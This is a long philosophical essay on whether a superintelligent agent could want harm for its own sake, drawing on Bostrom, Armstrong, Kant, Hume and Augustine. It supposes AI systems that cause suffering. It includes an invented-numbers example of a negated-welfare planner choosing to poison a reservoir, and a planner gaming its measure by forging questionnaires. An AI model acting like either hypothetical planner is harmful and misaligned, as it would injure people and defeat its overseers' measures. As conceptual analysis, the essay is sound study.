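# Can a superintelligent agent be consistently malicious, or does sustained evil need human motives?

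## What do malice, evil and superintelligence mean in this question?

Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether a mind far more intelligent than any human could be malicious and stay that way. One old view is that evil rests on a kind of mistake, so a mind that made very few mistakes would eventually stop being evil. A rival view is that intelligence is skill at getting what one wants and is compatible with almost any want, so a brilliant agent could want others to suffer and become extremely good at making them suffer. Others suspect that lasting cruelty depends on hatred, fear and wounded pride, which humans have because of how they evolved and which a machine might lack. Some people who worry about advanced AI think malice is the wrong concern, because a powerful system could kill just as many people without ill will.

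People in this debate often mean different things by "malice", "evil" and "consistent", and an answer that is right for one meaning can be wrong for another.

### Superintelligence and goals

The usual definition of superintelligence comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book of that name. AISafety.info's *What is "superintelligence"?* explains that Bostrom means any intellect that greatly outperforms humans in "virtually all domains of interest". A chess program that beats every human at chess is not superintelligent, because it excels in only one domain. The definition doesn't require a machine, since a human with enough technological enhancement would qualify.

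Intelligence is used here in a fairly narrow sense, which Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, describes as something like "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". Some philosophers include more in "rationality", such as a sensitivity to what is objectively worth doing. It is better to start from the narrow sense, because a definition of superintelligence that included this sensitivity might rule out malice without any argument.

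An agent pursues its final goals for their own sake and its instrumental goals only because they help it achieve the final ones. Someone saving for a house wants the money instrumentally. Bostrom gives the example of an AI whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay. It would not value survival for its own sake, but it would usually have reason to survive so that it could keep counting.

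Theorists often write final goals down as a utility function, a rule *u* that gives every possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. The agent then picks the action *a* with the highest expected utility:

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × *u*(*o*)

This is the average of the numbers over all outcomes *o*, with each outcome weighted by how likely it is if the agent does *a*. Intelligence shows up in how accurate the probabilities are and how many useful actions the agent thinks of. What the agent wants sits in *u*. Real people and real AI systems fit this picture only loosely, but it gives a clean way to say what malice would be. Suppose *u* depends partly on how well some other person, Beth, is doing:

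*u*(*o*) = *v*(*o*) + *w* × *b*(*o*)

Here *b* measures how well Beth fares and *v* covers everything else the agent cares about. If *w* is positive, the agent wishes Beth well. If *w* is zero, the agent is indifferent to what happens to her. If *w* is negative, the agent counts Beth's losses as gains and will give up some of *v* to bring them about. An agent with *w* at zero can still set out to hurt Beth if hurting her raises *v*.

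Developers do not write a function like this into language models, the AI systems that most people now use. A language model is a program that learns to write by learning to predict text from an enormous quantity of it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes training as repeatedly adjusting a model's weights, which are numbers that set how strongly the parts of its network affect one another. Most of the computing goes into pre-training, in which the model learns patterns from a very large body of data. Developers then refine the model through fine-tuning, which is further training on additional, usually more specialised data, and reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones. Any goals a language model has must come from this process, and researchers have to work out afterwards what those goals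 are.

### Three accounts of malice

Malice might be a feeling, a desire or a disposition to behave in a certain way. Philosophers who write about evil people have considered much the same options, and their counterexamples apply well to malice.

On the feeling account, a malicious person hates someone or takes pleasure in someone's pain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Concept of Evil* (2013) describes Colin McGinn's theory that an evil character "derives pleasure from pain and pain from pleasure". The philosopher Todd Calder replies with the example of a man called John, who can't help feeling pleasure when he sees others in pain. John doesn't want the feeling, and it horrifies him. Calder thinks John deserves pity, and it does seem odd to call him malicious when the feeling goes against everything he values.

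The disposition account defines a malicious agent by its conduct, as one that reliably does harm. This is useful when the agent is a machine, because outsiders can observe its behaviour but may not know what, if anything, it feels. But the definition also covers agents who do harm without seeking it. Calder imagines a driver who routinely runs down pedestrians because he has no concern for their well-being, and who feels nothing as he does it. He is dangerous and arguably evil, but he isn't trying to cause anyone pain. The definition also leaves out a sadist who longs to hurt people but is too cowardly to do it.

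The remaining sense of malice is desire, which means wanting another's harm for its own sake, whether or not any feeling goes with it. Whether something with no feelings could have such a desire is a separate dispute. This sense fits the question best because it concerns what an agent is trying to achieve, and a more capable agent achieves more of what it tries for. The driver who kills a pedestrian is a case of indifference, which means giving another's harm no weight, neither seeking it nor avoiding it for its own sake.

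One problem with the desire account is that nobody can observe a desire directly, and the same act can come from quite different desires. Someone who watches an agent hurt people a hundred times has good evidence that it is disposed to hurt people, but may still not know whether the harm mattered to it.

### Malice in law

Malice has a different meaning in law. Under a standard murder instruction in the California Courts' *CALCRIM 2025 Supplement* (2025), jurors can convict only if they find that the defendant had a state of mind called "malice aforethought", which "does not require hatred or ill will toward the victim". This malice can be express or implied. A defendant had express malice if he unlawfully intended to kill. He had implied malice if he intentionally did something whose natural and probable consequences were dangerous to human life, knew at the time that it was dangerous, and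 deliberately acted with conscious disregard for life. A drunk driver who kills a stranger can meet the test for implied malice. Malice aforethought must come before the fatal act, but it requires no deliberation and no particular length of time.

Federal law is similar. In *U.S. v. Houser* (1997), an appeals court accepted that a jury could infer malice if a defendant acted "recklessly with extreme disregard for human life".

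Much of what the law calls malice is extreme indifference. This suits courts, which have to decide how severely to treat a killing, because a reckless killing does the victim the same harm as an intentional one. But it makes the legal definition a poor guide to motives. If courts treated a superintelligence as a person, they could find that it had malice aforethought even if it cared only about sand.

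### Spite and sadism

Writers on AI risk have tried to define malicious final goals more precisely. Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, call an agent spiteful if, at least under some conditions, it is intrinsically motivated to frustrate other agents' preferences. Such an agent might value thwarting anyone at all, only members of some group, or only those it believes have wronged it. The definition excludes punishment that serves a further purpose, so a shopkeeper who prosecutes every shoplifter purely to deter others is not spiteful, however harsh he is.

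*Sadism and s-risks from first principles* (Buhler, 2025) defines sadism as an intrinsic preference for more suffering in a given context, including cases where the sadist thinks the victim deserves it. Psychologists usually define it more narrowly. *Sadism* (Foulkes, 2019), a review of the research, describes it as a personality trait marked by enjoyment of other people's pain, while acknowledging a debate over exactly what sadism is. Buhler deliberately leaves out enjoyment. Someone can want a criminal to suffer, work to bring it about and find it fair when it happens, without taking any pleasure in it. The wider definition is also more useful for discussing machines, since it doesn't assume an answer to whether they can enjoy anything.

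A novelist wants above all for her last manuscript to survive her. An enemy secretly burns it, and she dies content a year later without ever finding out. The burning gives a purely spiteful enemy everything he wanted, because her dearest wish has failed, but it gives a pure sadist nothing, because she didn't suffer. The sadist would have done better to leave the manuscript alone and tell her he had burned it. In the notation above, the spiteful enemy's *b* measures how far Beth gets what she wants, while the sadist's *b* measures how free she is from suffering.

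In humans, sadism and spite mostly occur together. Buhler thinks people rarely violate someone's preference for its own sake without caring about the reaction, and points to survey research in which the two traits correlate. They are still worth separating, partly because some spite makes an agent harder to bully. Designers might want to keep a little for that reason, which doesn't justify keeping a taste for suffering. That seems right, although an agent could also deter bullies for purely instrumental reasons.

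Both are forms of malice, but there are others. Someone might want a rival to become stupid and happy, with every wish satisfied because the rival now wishes for almost nothing. If that counts as harm, wanting it for its own sake is malice that aims at neither suffering nor frustration.

### Evil acts and evil characters

"Evil" adds a moral judgment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes a broad sense, in which a toothache is an evil, from a narrow sense that covers only the most morally despicable acts and people. The narrow sense is relevant here, and it applies only to moral agents. A hurricane or a rattlesnake can kill without doing evil. Calling a superintelligence malicious therefore assumes only that it wants certain things, while calling it evil assumes that it is morally responsible for what it does.

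Most philosophers require an evil act to be wrong and to have some connection to serious harm. Their main disagreement is about motive. Hillel Steiner holds that an evil act is a wrong act that its doer enjoys. Critics answer that a serial killer who took no pleasure in killing would still be doing evil, and that someone who enjoyed telling a white lie would not. Claudia Card defines evils as "reasonably foreseeable intolerable harms produced by inexcusable wrongs", so the motive could be greed, ambition or obedience. Calder says the agent must desire significant harm to the victim, or something that can't happen without that harm, for the sake of a goal that isn't worth it. A killer who wants only an inheritance can meet both Card's and Calder's definitions, so under either one an act can be evil without malice.

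A single evil act doesn't establish an evil character. In the psychologist Stanley Milgram's experiments, most ordinary people were willing to give an innocent stranger what they believed were dangerous electric shocks when a researcher told them to. If being capable of an evil act under some conditions made a person evil, most people would be evil. The philosopher Luke Russell tries to avoid this conclusion by counting as evil only people who are strongly disposed to do evil when nobody is deceiving, threatening, coercing or pressuring them. Calder isn't convinced that ordinary people should be excluded so easily, and thinks many might become evil in a bad enough environment. The cowardly sadist, by contrast, plausibly has an evil character despite having committed no evil acts.

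The question about superintelligence is closer to the one about character. A single malicious act, or a malicious hour, would not settle it.

### What "consistent" could mean

Consistent malice may mean malice that lasts, holds across situations, or survives the agent's own reflection.

Lasting is the most familiar of these. Some philosophers hold that evil people have unusually fixed characters. Calder doubts that evil requires this, and compares Darlene, who is firmly disposed to do evil, with Geoff, who is also disposed to do evil but is so capricious that he might change by next year. Geoff may well be evil now, but he isn't consistently evil. A motive can also last without showing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an evil person stranded for years on a desert island, with no victims and no time to think about anything but survival. If the cruel desires would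 return as soon as someone else washed ashore, it is natural to say that the person had the disposition all along.

Requiring malice to hold across situations is a strong demand. Daniel Haybron argues that to be evil is to be consistently vicious, with almost no empathy or concern for anyone. Critics respond with the example of Bob, who loves torturing children but also volunteers at a care home out of real compassion for the elderly. Most people would call Bob evil, so evil can't require malice towards everyone. Human malice seems to be mostly selective in this way. Macé and colleagues note that a general wish to seriously harm others is rare in people, while a wish to punish perceived wrongdoers is ubiquitous. An agent could therefore be consistently malicious towards a narrow target, like a family that keeps up a feud for a century and is kind to everyone else.

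John would fail the test of reflection. Even if his pleasure in pain lasted all his life and arose in every situation, he would still get rid of it if he could. A different man might look calmly at his own cruelty, understand exactly where it came from, and be glad of it. This may be the hardest of the three tests for a superintelligence, since it might be able to rewrite its own goals and remove any motive it disowned. Bostrom allows for agents that have final goals about their own goals, such as becoming an agent motivated by compassion. A malicious agent with that goal would be working against its own malice.

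### Five cases

The definitions give quite different results when applied to the same people. The last column assumes that the victim dies.

| Case | Malicious feeling? | Wants the harm for its own sake? | Disposed to do harm? | Legal malice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torturer who enjoys it | Yes, pleasure in pain | Usually; this is sadism | Yes, given a victim | Yes, if he knows he is endangering life |
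| Avenger | Usually, hatred or anger | Yes, for those he blames; spite, sadism or both | Yes, towards those he blames | Usually, if he means to kill |
| Extortionist | Not needed | No, the harm backs up a threat | Yes, when people refuse to pay | Yes, if he means to kill or knowingly endangers life |
| Hired killer | Not needed | No, he wants the fee | Yes, when someone pays | Yes, he intends the death |
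| Machine that clears a city to build factories | Not needed | No, it is indifferent | Yes, when people are in the way | Yes, if the law treated it as a person and it knew people would die |

The column for desire separates the cases, while the columns for behaviour and law hardly do. A rough test for desire is to give the agent everything else it wants, without the harm, and see whether it still lacks something. An extortionist who gets his money straight away lacks nothing. Neither does a hired killer whose target dies in his sleep, if the client pays anyway. A machine offered an empty plain that suits factories as well as the city does, and is no harder to use, has no reason to prefer the city. But an avenger who learns that his enemy died peacefully after a long and happy life will feel cheated. If he doesn't, because he only ever wanted a reputation for hitting back, he belongs with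 the extortionist.

The torturer is harder to classify. People describe a sadist as someone who wants others to suffer for the pleasure of it, which can mean that he wants the suffering only as a way to get the pleasure. A test is to offer him a pill that gives exactly the same enjoyment with nobody hurt. If he takes it and is satisfied, pleasure was his final goal and the pain was instrumental, which makes him similar to the hired killer. If he refuses because he wants a real victim in real pain, he is malicious in the full sense.

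## Can any agent want harm for its own sake?

The torturer who refuses the pill wants another person's pain for its own sake. Many philosophers have doubted that anyone could have such a motive. Most of them made claims about human beings, which leaves open what a machine might want. A few made claims about what it means to act at all, and if they are right, no agent could be purely malicious.

### The guise of the good

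The broadest doubt comes from the guise of the good, the doctrine that an agent wants something only because it sees some good in it. Tenenbaum traces the idea to Plato's early dialogues in *Guise of the Good* (2013). Schmid points to the *Meno* in *The Guise of the Bad in Augustine's Pear Theft*. In that dialogue, Socrates argues that people who do bad things believe them to be good, since bad things make people miserable and nobody wants to be miserable.

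The doctrine appeals to modern philosophers because it helps explain how people act for reasons. Suppose a cook adds sage to a stew to improve the taste. Her belief that sage will improve it, even combined with the bare thought "I improve the taste", doesn't give her a reason to do anything. Donald Davidson expressed her desire as a value judgment, "it is desirable to improve the taste", which together with her belief implies that adding sage is desirable too. Velleman (1992), who attacks the doctrine in *The Guise of the Good*, treats this move as one of its main sources. If every desire is a judgment of value, anyone who acts on a desire is pursuing something they judge to be good.

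Elizabeth Anscombe, who defended the doctrine in her book *Intention* (1957), imagined a man who says he wants a saucer of mud, but has no use for it and can't name anything attractive about it. Anscombe called this "fair nonsense", because nobody can make sense of the want until he says what is desirable about the mud. A man who wanted a stranger's leg to break, and could say nothing in favour of it, would be just as baffling. Tenenbaum doesn't think such examples settle much, because Anscombe's opponents can always reply that these desires are peculiar but coherent.

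Even if the doctrine is true, an agent can be malicious if it sees something good in another's suffering. The avenger does, because he thinks his enemy deserves to suffer. The doctrine allows this because "good" here doesn't mean morally good. Tenenbaum points out that psychopaths aren't counterexamples to the doctrine, since they may pursue what they think good without caring about morality.

The doctrine excludes an agent who wants harm because it is bad and sees no good in it at all. Fremstedal (2019), in *Demonic despair under the guise of the good?*, reserves the word "diabolic" for evil of this kind. Malice doesn't have to be diabolic, so to show that it is impossible, a defender of the doctrine needs the further premise that nobody could find another's harm good in itself, as opposed to good for something else.

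Oderberg (2015) reports in *All for the Good* that philosophers also disagree about whether the doctrine concerns actions, intentions, reasons or desires, and about whether it would be a conceptual truth about agency. The doctrine would apply to a superintelligence if it were a conceptual truth, but not if it were only a generalisation about people.

### Hobbes, Butler, Hume and Kant

Hobbes (1651), in *Of Man*, the first part of *Leviathan*, defines cruelty as "contempt, or little sense of the calamity of others". By contempt he means neither desiring a thing nor hating it, so a cruel man is indifferent to other people's suffering. Hobbes thinks this indifference comes from feeling safe, since people feel pity when they imagine that the same disaster could happen to them. He does "not conceive it possible" that anyone could take pleasure in other people's great harms "without other end of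 his own".

Hobbes gives no argument for this, but his other definitions suggest how he would explain apparent exceptions. Revengefulness is a desire to hurt someone in order to make him condemn something he has done, so the hurt has a purpose. People laugh at a defect in someone else because the comparison makes them pleased with themselves. But Hobbes's theory of value doesn't rule out wanting harm for its own sake. He holds that nothing is good or evil in itself and that each person calls good whatever he desires, so someone who desired his neighbour's ruin would call it good. His doubt that anyone has such a desire must therefore rest on which appetites people happen to have. He thought that people are born with a few appetites and acquire the rest from experience, and an agent with a different origin might end up with different ones.

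Joseph Butler, an Anglican clergyman, disagreed with Hobbes about almost everything else in human motivation, but he reached a similar conclusion in the first of the sermons he published in 1726. He claimed that, apart from emulation and resentment, people feel no ill will towards each other, just as they feel no hatred of themselves. He also thought that nobody loves injustice or treachery. People want things like money and honour, and even the worst of them would rather get these by innocent means if those were as easy and worked as well. An example is the extortionist who is satisfied once he has his money. Butler thought that the envious man, similarly, wants to equal or surpass his rival and drags him down only as a means to that.

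Resentment is harder for Butler to explain. An avenger whose enemy dies peacefully has lost what he wanted, and no innocent means could have supplied it. Butler added to the difficulty in a later sermon, where he argued that people enjoy getting a thing because they already wanted it. If so, a person who takes pleasure in someone's ruin may have wanted the ruin beforehand, and then the pleasure can't be the "other end" that explains the desire away. Butler also conceded that some people lack ordinary affection for others, but answered that the bulk of mankind is the proper guide to human nature. That answer was fair enough for showing that people are made for society, but it doesn't help much with whether malice is possible, since one exception would be enough to show that it is.

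Hume is more cautious in *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). He writes that "Absolute, unprovoked, disinterested malice has never perhaps place in any human breast", and suggests that even Nero may have been cruel out of constant fear and resentment. Hume thinks people naturally prefer the happiness of society when self-interest, revenge or envy doesn't get in the way. Just before this passage, he discusses the Manicheans, who believed in a good god and an evil one, and reasons that every act of justice or humanity would displease the evil god. He could evidently conceive of a mind with disinterested malice, even though he doubted that any human had one.

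Immanuel Kant argued in part one of *Religion within the Boundaries of Mere Reason* (1793) that an evil person still recognizes the moral law but ranks it below self-love, and obeys it when obeying suits him. A being that defied the law for the sake of defiance would be diabolical, and Kant denied that humans are like that. As Fremstedal puts it, the evil Kant describes attracts people because it serves their interests, not because it is evil.

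Kant denied that humans do evil for evil's sake, but he accepted something very close to malice, since in the same part of the book he lists joy in other people's misfortunes among the vices humans actually have. One of his reasons for the denial may also apply beyond humans, because he thought it contradictory for a free agent to be exempt from the moral law. That reason would cover a superintelligence only if it were free in Kant's demanding sense, and the definition of superintelligence doesn't require that.

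These four arguments give little reason to think that malice is impossible for every agent, because Hobbes, Butler and Hume describe people, and Kant's wider claim is not about malice.

### Augustine's pears and Schopenhauer's third motive

The most famous testimony on the other side, that a person can want to do wrong for its own sake, comes from Augustine's *Confessions*. One night in his sixteenth year, he and some friends stripped a pear tree near his family's vineyard. They weren't hungry, and Augustine already had better pears. They ate a few and threw the rest to the pigs. He writes, "It was foul, and I loved it," and insists that he was after the theft itself.

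Augustine isn't satisfied with the explanation that he stole the pears just to do wrong, because he assumes that crimes have intelligible motives. A murderer wants his victim's wife or estate, fears a loss, or burns for revenge, and nobody would believe he killed for the delight of killing. Even Catiline, a Roman conspirator known for gratuitous cruelty, reportedly practised it to keep his hand and heart from growing idle, so that he could eventually seize the city and win power and wealth. Augustine therefore looks for a motive for his own theft. One possibility he considers is that breaking a rule with impunity gave him a false likeness of God's freedom. Another is that he did it for the company, since boys in a gang are ashamed not to be shameless and he is sure he wouldn't have done it alone.

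Thomas Aquinas thought these suggestions resolved the puzzle, because they made the theft a means to fitting in, to a new experience or to the thrill of breaking a rule. Schmid objects that the explanations seem to conflict, since a boy determined to prove that nobody can command him shouldn't be so ready to do what his friends want. The philosopher Scott MacDonald holds that Augustine stole only because he had both motives, but Schmid thinks this underrates how opposed they are. Schmid instead treats the theft as something the boys did jointly, and he leaves some room for the idea that they did it because it was bad.

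The pears are better evidence of perversity than of malice, since the boys hardly seem to have been thinking about the owner. But Augustine also blames his friendships for a "craving for others' loss, without desire for my own profit or revenge", which is very close to wanting harm for its own sake. He was recalling his adolescence nearly thirty years later, though, in a book meant to show how far he had fallen, so it would be unwise to rely heavily on his account. One genuine human case would be enough to prove that some agents can be purely malicious, while finding none would leave the question open for other kinds of agent.

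Arthur Schopenhauer thought people commonly want harm for its own sake. In *On the Basis of Morality* (1840), he traces all human action to three basic motives. Egoism aims at one's own good, compassion aims at another's good, and malice aims at another's harm. An egoist helps nobody and will injure anyone if he benefits, so he treats another's pain as a means. A malicious person wants the pain itself and will injure people even if he suffers some harm by doing so.

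Schopenhauer seems to contradict this in *The World as Will and Representation*, where he describes the wicked man as so tormented that he seeks relief in the sight of other people's suffering. Hobbes could have accepted that, because relief is an end of one's own. But Schopenhauer adds that the suffering becomes an end in itself. Both claims can be true if the desire to see suffering began as a search for relief but no longer aims at it. Someone may take up the piano as a child to please her parents and at forty play for its own sake, and cruelty could presumably develop in the same way. If so, the selfish origin of someone's malice doesn't show that it was never really malice.

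### Anscombe and Velleman on Milton's Satan

The philosopher Michael Stocker's 1979 paper "Desiring the Bad" consists largely of counterexamples to the guise of the good. Some concern people who are depressed, or in the listless state that medieval writers called accidie, and who see plenty of good to be done but have no will to do any of it. These cases show at most that people can value things without wanting them, whereas pure malice requires wanting things without valuing them. Stocker also claims that people often desire what they regard as worthless or bad, and desire it as such.

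Velleman tries to explain how this could be. He grants that wanting something involves regarding it as good, but only in the very thin sense of treating it as something to be brought about. Believing and imagining something likewise both involve regarding it as true, yet someone who imagines being rich isn't judging that he is rich. Belief counts as a judgment because the mind regulates it in a way designed to track the truth. For desire to count as a judgment of value, the mind would have to regulate it so as to track what is really worth bringing about, and Velleman sees no reason to think that it does. In his view, desire instead tracks what an agent could attain. For example, someone can wish that yesterday had gone differently but can't, strictly speaking, want it to have.

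He supports this by comparing openly bad desires with openly false beliefs. People in self-destructive moods want things they think of as harms. But nobody can believe "I am five inches taller than I really am", because its content makes it obviously false. If desire aimed at the good as belief aims at the truth, wanting something while thinking of it as bad would be just as impossible.

Velleman and Anscombe disagree most sharply about Satan in John Milton's *Paradise Lost*, who responds to his defeat by saying "Evil be thou my Good". Anscombe thinks one can still ask Satan what the good of evil is. He might answer that ordinary goodness is slavish and inglorious, and that choosing evil keeps his will free. This answer makes his choice intelligible, but only by giving him an aim that others can recognise as attractive. Velleman objects that this Satan still loves the good, since he is really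 after liberty and glory, and calls him "a rather sappy Satan". Velleman thinks a truly satanic Satan would want what he correctly believes is not worth wanting.

Fremstedal reports a good reply from Tenenbaum. If badness as such attracts Satan, he should also be drawn to foul-tasting food, badly played music and tedious activities, but he shows no interest in any of them. Something more particular seems to attract him, such as defying God, and that would answer Anscombe's question about what he sees in it. The reply works only against diabolic evil, though. A malicious agent wants its victims to come to harm, so it has no reason to be drawn to bad food or music that harms no one.

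Velleman also describes a man in such despair that he smashes his crockery because it seems an utterly worthless thing to do. The man isn't trying to feel better, and would stop if he thought that smashing things was good for him. Fremstedal notes that one can despair only over the loss of something one valued, so the man must have started out caring about the good. That seems true of how he came to despair, but it doesn't show that he is still pursuing some good when he smashes the plates.

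In the most defensible version of the guise of the good, which Tenenbaum holds, wanting something involves its *appearing* good, not a belief that it is good. Similarly, two lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion still look unequal to someone who has measured them and knows they are equal. This version can explain Gary Watson's example of a losing squash player who has an urge to smash his racket into his opponent, although on reflection he sees no value in doing so. Hurting his opponent appears good to him for a moment, even though he doesn't believe it is.

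But this defence of the doctrine leaves malice possible. If another person's pain can appear good to a squash player, nothing in the doctrine prevents it from appearing good to other agents, or for longer than a moment. Tenenbaum suspects that examples alone won't settle the dispute over the guise of the good, but the possibility of malice may not depend on who is right. Velleman's argument is about what agency requires, so if he is right, any agent could in principle want harm, even as something bad. If Tenenbaum is right, an agent can still want harm so long as the harm appears good to it.

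Anscombe's demand does raise a difficulty for machines, because an artificial agent might give no answer that makes sense when asked what it sees in human misery. People would then be unable to understand its motive in the way they understand a cook's or even an avenger's. But its designers might still explain and predict everything it does, and our inability to empathize with such an agent is no evidence that it can't exist.

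### The orthogonality thesis

AI researchers have instead asked what kinds of agent someone could build. The standard answer is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent of almost any intelligence could, in principle, have almost any final goal. The name comes from orthogonal axes, which are at right angles like those on a graph, and a position on one doesn't fix a position on the other.

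Bostrom qualifies his orthogonality thesis by noting that a very simple system may not have the memory for very complicated goals, and that an intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He also says the thesis is about what is possible, and doesn't imply that it would be easy to give a superintelligence a chosen goal. Hume's view that beliefs can't move anyone to act without some desire supports the thesis, because on that view learning more facts never forces an agent to want anything new. But the thesis could hold even if Hume is wrong, because an agent might have standing desires strong enough to override whatever its beliefs would otherwise move it to do.

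Armstrong defends a narrower version of the thesis in *General Purpose Intelligence*. He says the thesis is false if taken literally, because some goals refer to the agent's own intelligence and others are too complicated to use. For example, an agent that needs five planets' worth of material to describe its goal will never get round to acting on it. He claims instead that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal outside these exceptions. Making people suffer is not one of the exceptions, because it doesn't refer to the agent's intelligence and, since some humans manage to aim at it, it can't be too complicated for a mind to hold.

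Armstrong begins with AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent that collects as much reward as possible. No computer could run AIXI, but its definition works with any reward signal, including one that gives reward whenever people suffer. Armstrong then imagines a being of this kind, with unlimited resources, trying to design an agent that could exist in our universe and would pursue the same goal as effectively as possible. If the being could succeed, a highly intelligent agent with that goal is physically possible, even though its designer is not.

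AIXI wouldn't be malicious in the strict sense, because it pursues reward, not harm for its own sake. If it found a way to set its own reward signal to the maximum, it would have no reason to keep hurting people, just as the torturer who takes the pill stops torturing. The practical agent it designs could be malicious in this sense. A designer who wanted people to suffer would do better to build an agent that cared about the suffering itself, because one that cared only about a signal might find a way to get it without hurting anyone.

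Someone who denies the thesis for a particular goal, such as human misery, must hold that a designer with unlimited resources would fail to build an effective agent with that goal, and that a human society with a million years and a strong incentive would fail too. They must also hold that no training by reward and no evolutionary pressure, on Earth or any other planet, could produce such an agent. Armstrong finds these claims extraordinarily strong, and it is hard to think of a reason to believe them that doesn't assume that intelligence and cruelty can't go together.

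For agents much smarter than any human, he adds an argument from oracles, systems that accurately answer questions about the consequences of actions. Suppose someone connects an oracle to an AI of ordinary human-level intelligence that wants people to suffer. The AI lists some possible actions, asks the oracle what each would lead to, and picks the one that would cause the most suffering. The combined system plans with superhuman skill toward a cruel goal. Anyone who denies that such a system is possible has to claim that nobody could build an oracle, or that its predictions would fail as soon as a cruel agent asked for them. But any superintelligence must be able to predict the results of its own actions, so it must already have the skill an oracle needs.

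Armstrong also describes an "anti-agent", whose only goal is to thwart the plans of a particular agent. He points out that vengeful people already come close, and that some would go on ruining a dead enemy's country because the enemy would have hated it. An anti-agent is purely spiteful in this report's terms, and the example suggests that a machine's goal may differ from a human motive only in degree.

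These arguments that an agent could want harm for its own sake seem considerably stronger than the historical arguments against it. Armstrong says they don't prove the thesis for agents that humans could actually build, though he thinks they make it more likely. They also don't show how often malicious agents would arise, or whether an agent would keep such a goal.

### Putting a minus sign before welfare

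The simplest construction needs only a planner and a function. Let *W*(*o*) be a number that measures how well people fare in outcome *o*. A benevolent planner chooses the action *a* that makes this sum as large as possible:

Σ P(*o* | *a*) × *W*(*o*)

Now put a minus sign in front of *W* and change nothing else. The planner maximises

Σ P(*o* | *a*) × (−*W*(*o*))

which is the same as making expected welfare as small as possible. In the notation used for Beth, *v* is zero and *w* is minus one, with everybody in Beth's place.

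Suppose the planner runs a town's water supply and has three options, with invented numbers for welfare.

| Action | Possible results | Expected welfare | Score after the minus sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair the treatment plant | 90% chance of 100, 10% chance of 0 | 90 | −90 |
| Do nothing | 20 for certain | 20 | −20 |
| Poison the reservoir | 70% chance of −200, 30% chance that someone notices in time, giving 10 | −137 | 137 |

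The benevolent planner repairs the plant and the altered one poisons the reservoir, but both use the same probabilities. Anything the planner knows about keeping water safe can also be used to make it unsafe, and getting better at chemistry or at predicting the town's inspectors would make it better at either job. Armstrong says more generally that orthogonality is trivially true for an agent with a utility function written into its program, because one can swap in any function.

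The character of the resulting agent depends on details of *W* that hardly matter while the sign is positive. If death scores zero and a life of torment scores less than zero, the altered planner prefers torment to death and will work to keep its victims alive. If *W* counts only happiness and can't fall below zero, no outcome is better for the planner than a painless death for everyone, so it has no reason to make anyone suffer. If *W* is an average, the planner can improve its score by killing everyone except the most miserable person. If *W* measures how far people get what they want, the planner tries to frustrate their desires, which is spite rather than the sadism that a measure of suffering would produce.

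The construction works only for a machine with a separate, readable function that feeds a general planner. Armstrong acknowledges that neural networks and humans aren't built that way, which is why he goes on to other arguments. In a language model, for example, nobody can find the line of code where the minus sign would go. But one working design is enough to prove that some possible agent has this goal.

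### Does the planner have a desire or only a target?

A critic can accept everything so far and still deny that the planner *wants* anything. A cruise missile has a target but bears it no ill will, and the altered planner may differ from the missile only in having a much better model of the world. If so, the construction shows that a machine could be extremely harmful, which nobody doubted, but not that it could be malicious.

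Whether this objection succeeds depends on what a desire has that a target lacks. It can't be a feeling, because malice as defined here doesn't require any. Armstrong offers an informal behavioural test, on which an agent has a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting positions. Something that ends up making ice cream whatever the circumstances has ice cream among its goals. The planner passes this test, but so does a river, which reaches the sea from almost anywhere. A better test is whether the agent does things *because* it predicts they will lead to the outcome. A river won't leave its bed today to avoid a dam that engineers will finish next year. The altered planner, by contrast, would give up the reservoir for another plan as soon as it learned that the town had switched to bottled water.

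On Velleman's account, to desire something is to treat it as something to be brought about, in a way that tracks what is attainable. The planner fits this account quite well, since it ranks outcomes by how far they are to be brought about and gives no weight to plans with no chance of success. Velleman deliberately stays neutral about what this treatment consists of in the mind. It could be a disposition to behave in certain ways, a representation stored in the right part of the mind, or something felt. The planner has trouble qualifying only if desire has to be felt.

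The guise of the good gives no reason to think the planner won't seek harm. Its defenders might object that the planner makes no value judgments and so isn't an agent in their sense, but then the doctrine doesn't apply to it. If they instead count a high score as the planner's way of seeing misery as good, the doctrine applies and the planner satisfies it.

The critic's objection is stronger against some other designs. Armstrong describes a machine with a simple monitoring part, which checks whether some goal is being met, and a clever planning part, which cares only about survival and gets erased if the monitor isn't satisfied. If the monitor checks for human misery, the whole machine will cause misery with great ingenuity, but the planning part does so only to survive, and the monitor needn't understand what suffering is. It is hard to find any part of the machine that wants people to suffer.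 Something similar can happen with the minus sign if *W* is a poor measure. Suppose *W* adds up answers to a questionnaire about life satisfaction. The altered planner would then seek low answers, and might get them by forging the forms and leaving everybody alone. Its goal only looks malicious, because a malicious goal has to be about how people actually fare, and an agent with such a goal wouldn't settle for forged forms.

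To predict what a system will do, knowing whether its goal is really about harm is much more important than knowing whether that goal counts as a desire. Bostrom allows for systems so alien that nothing in them corresponds to human beliefs and desires, and he notes that such a system could still pursue a goal with great intelligence. If that goal were harm, the system's lack of human-like desires would not make its victims any better off.

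The distinction matters more for blame. A planner that merely has a target may be no more morally responsible than a missile. If so, it isn't evil, and the blame belongs to whoever put in the minus sign.

The distinction could also affect whether anyone can persuade the system to stop. An avenger wants his enemy to suffer because he believes the enemy wronged him, and he may stop if he learns that someone else did it. The minus-sign planner's goal doesn't depend on any belief about what anyone has done, so proof that its victims are innocent would give it no reason to stop. If it has only a target, it would be harder to talk out of cruelty than most people who hate someone.

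## Would a superintelligence see that malice is wrong and give it up?

An agent that wants people to suffer might discover that this is bad to want. Clever people are often good at noticing mistakes in their own thinking, and a superintelligence should be much better at it, so perhaps its malice wouldn't last. The philosopher Leonard Dung's summary of *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?* (2024) repeats the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great scientists of the twentieth century supported Nazi Germany. Their intelligence may have helped them see how evil it was.

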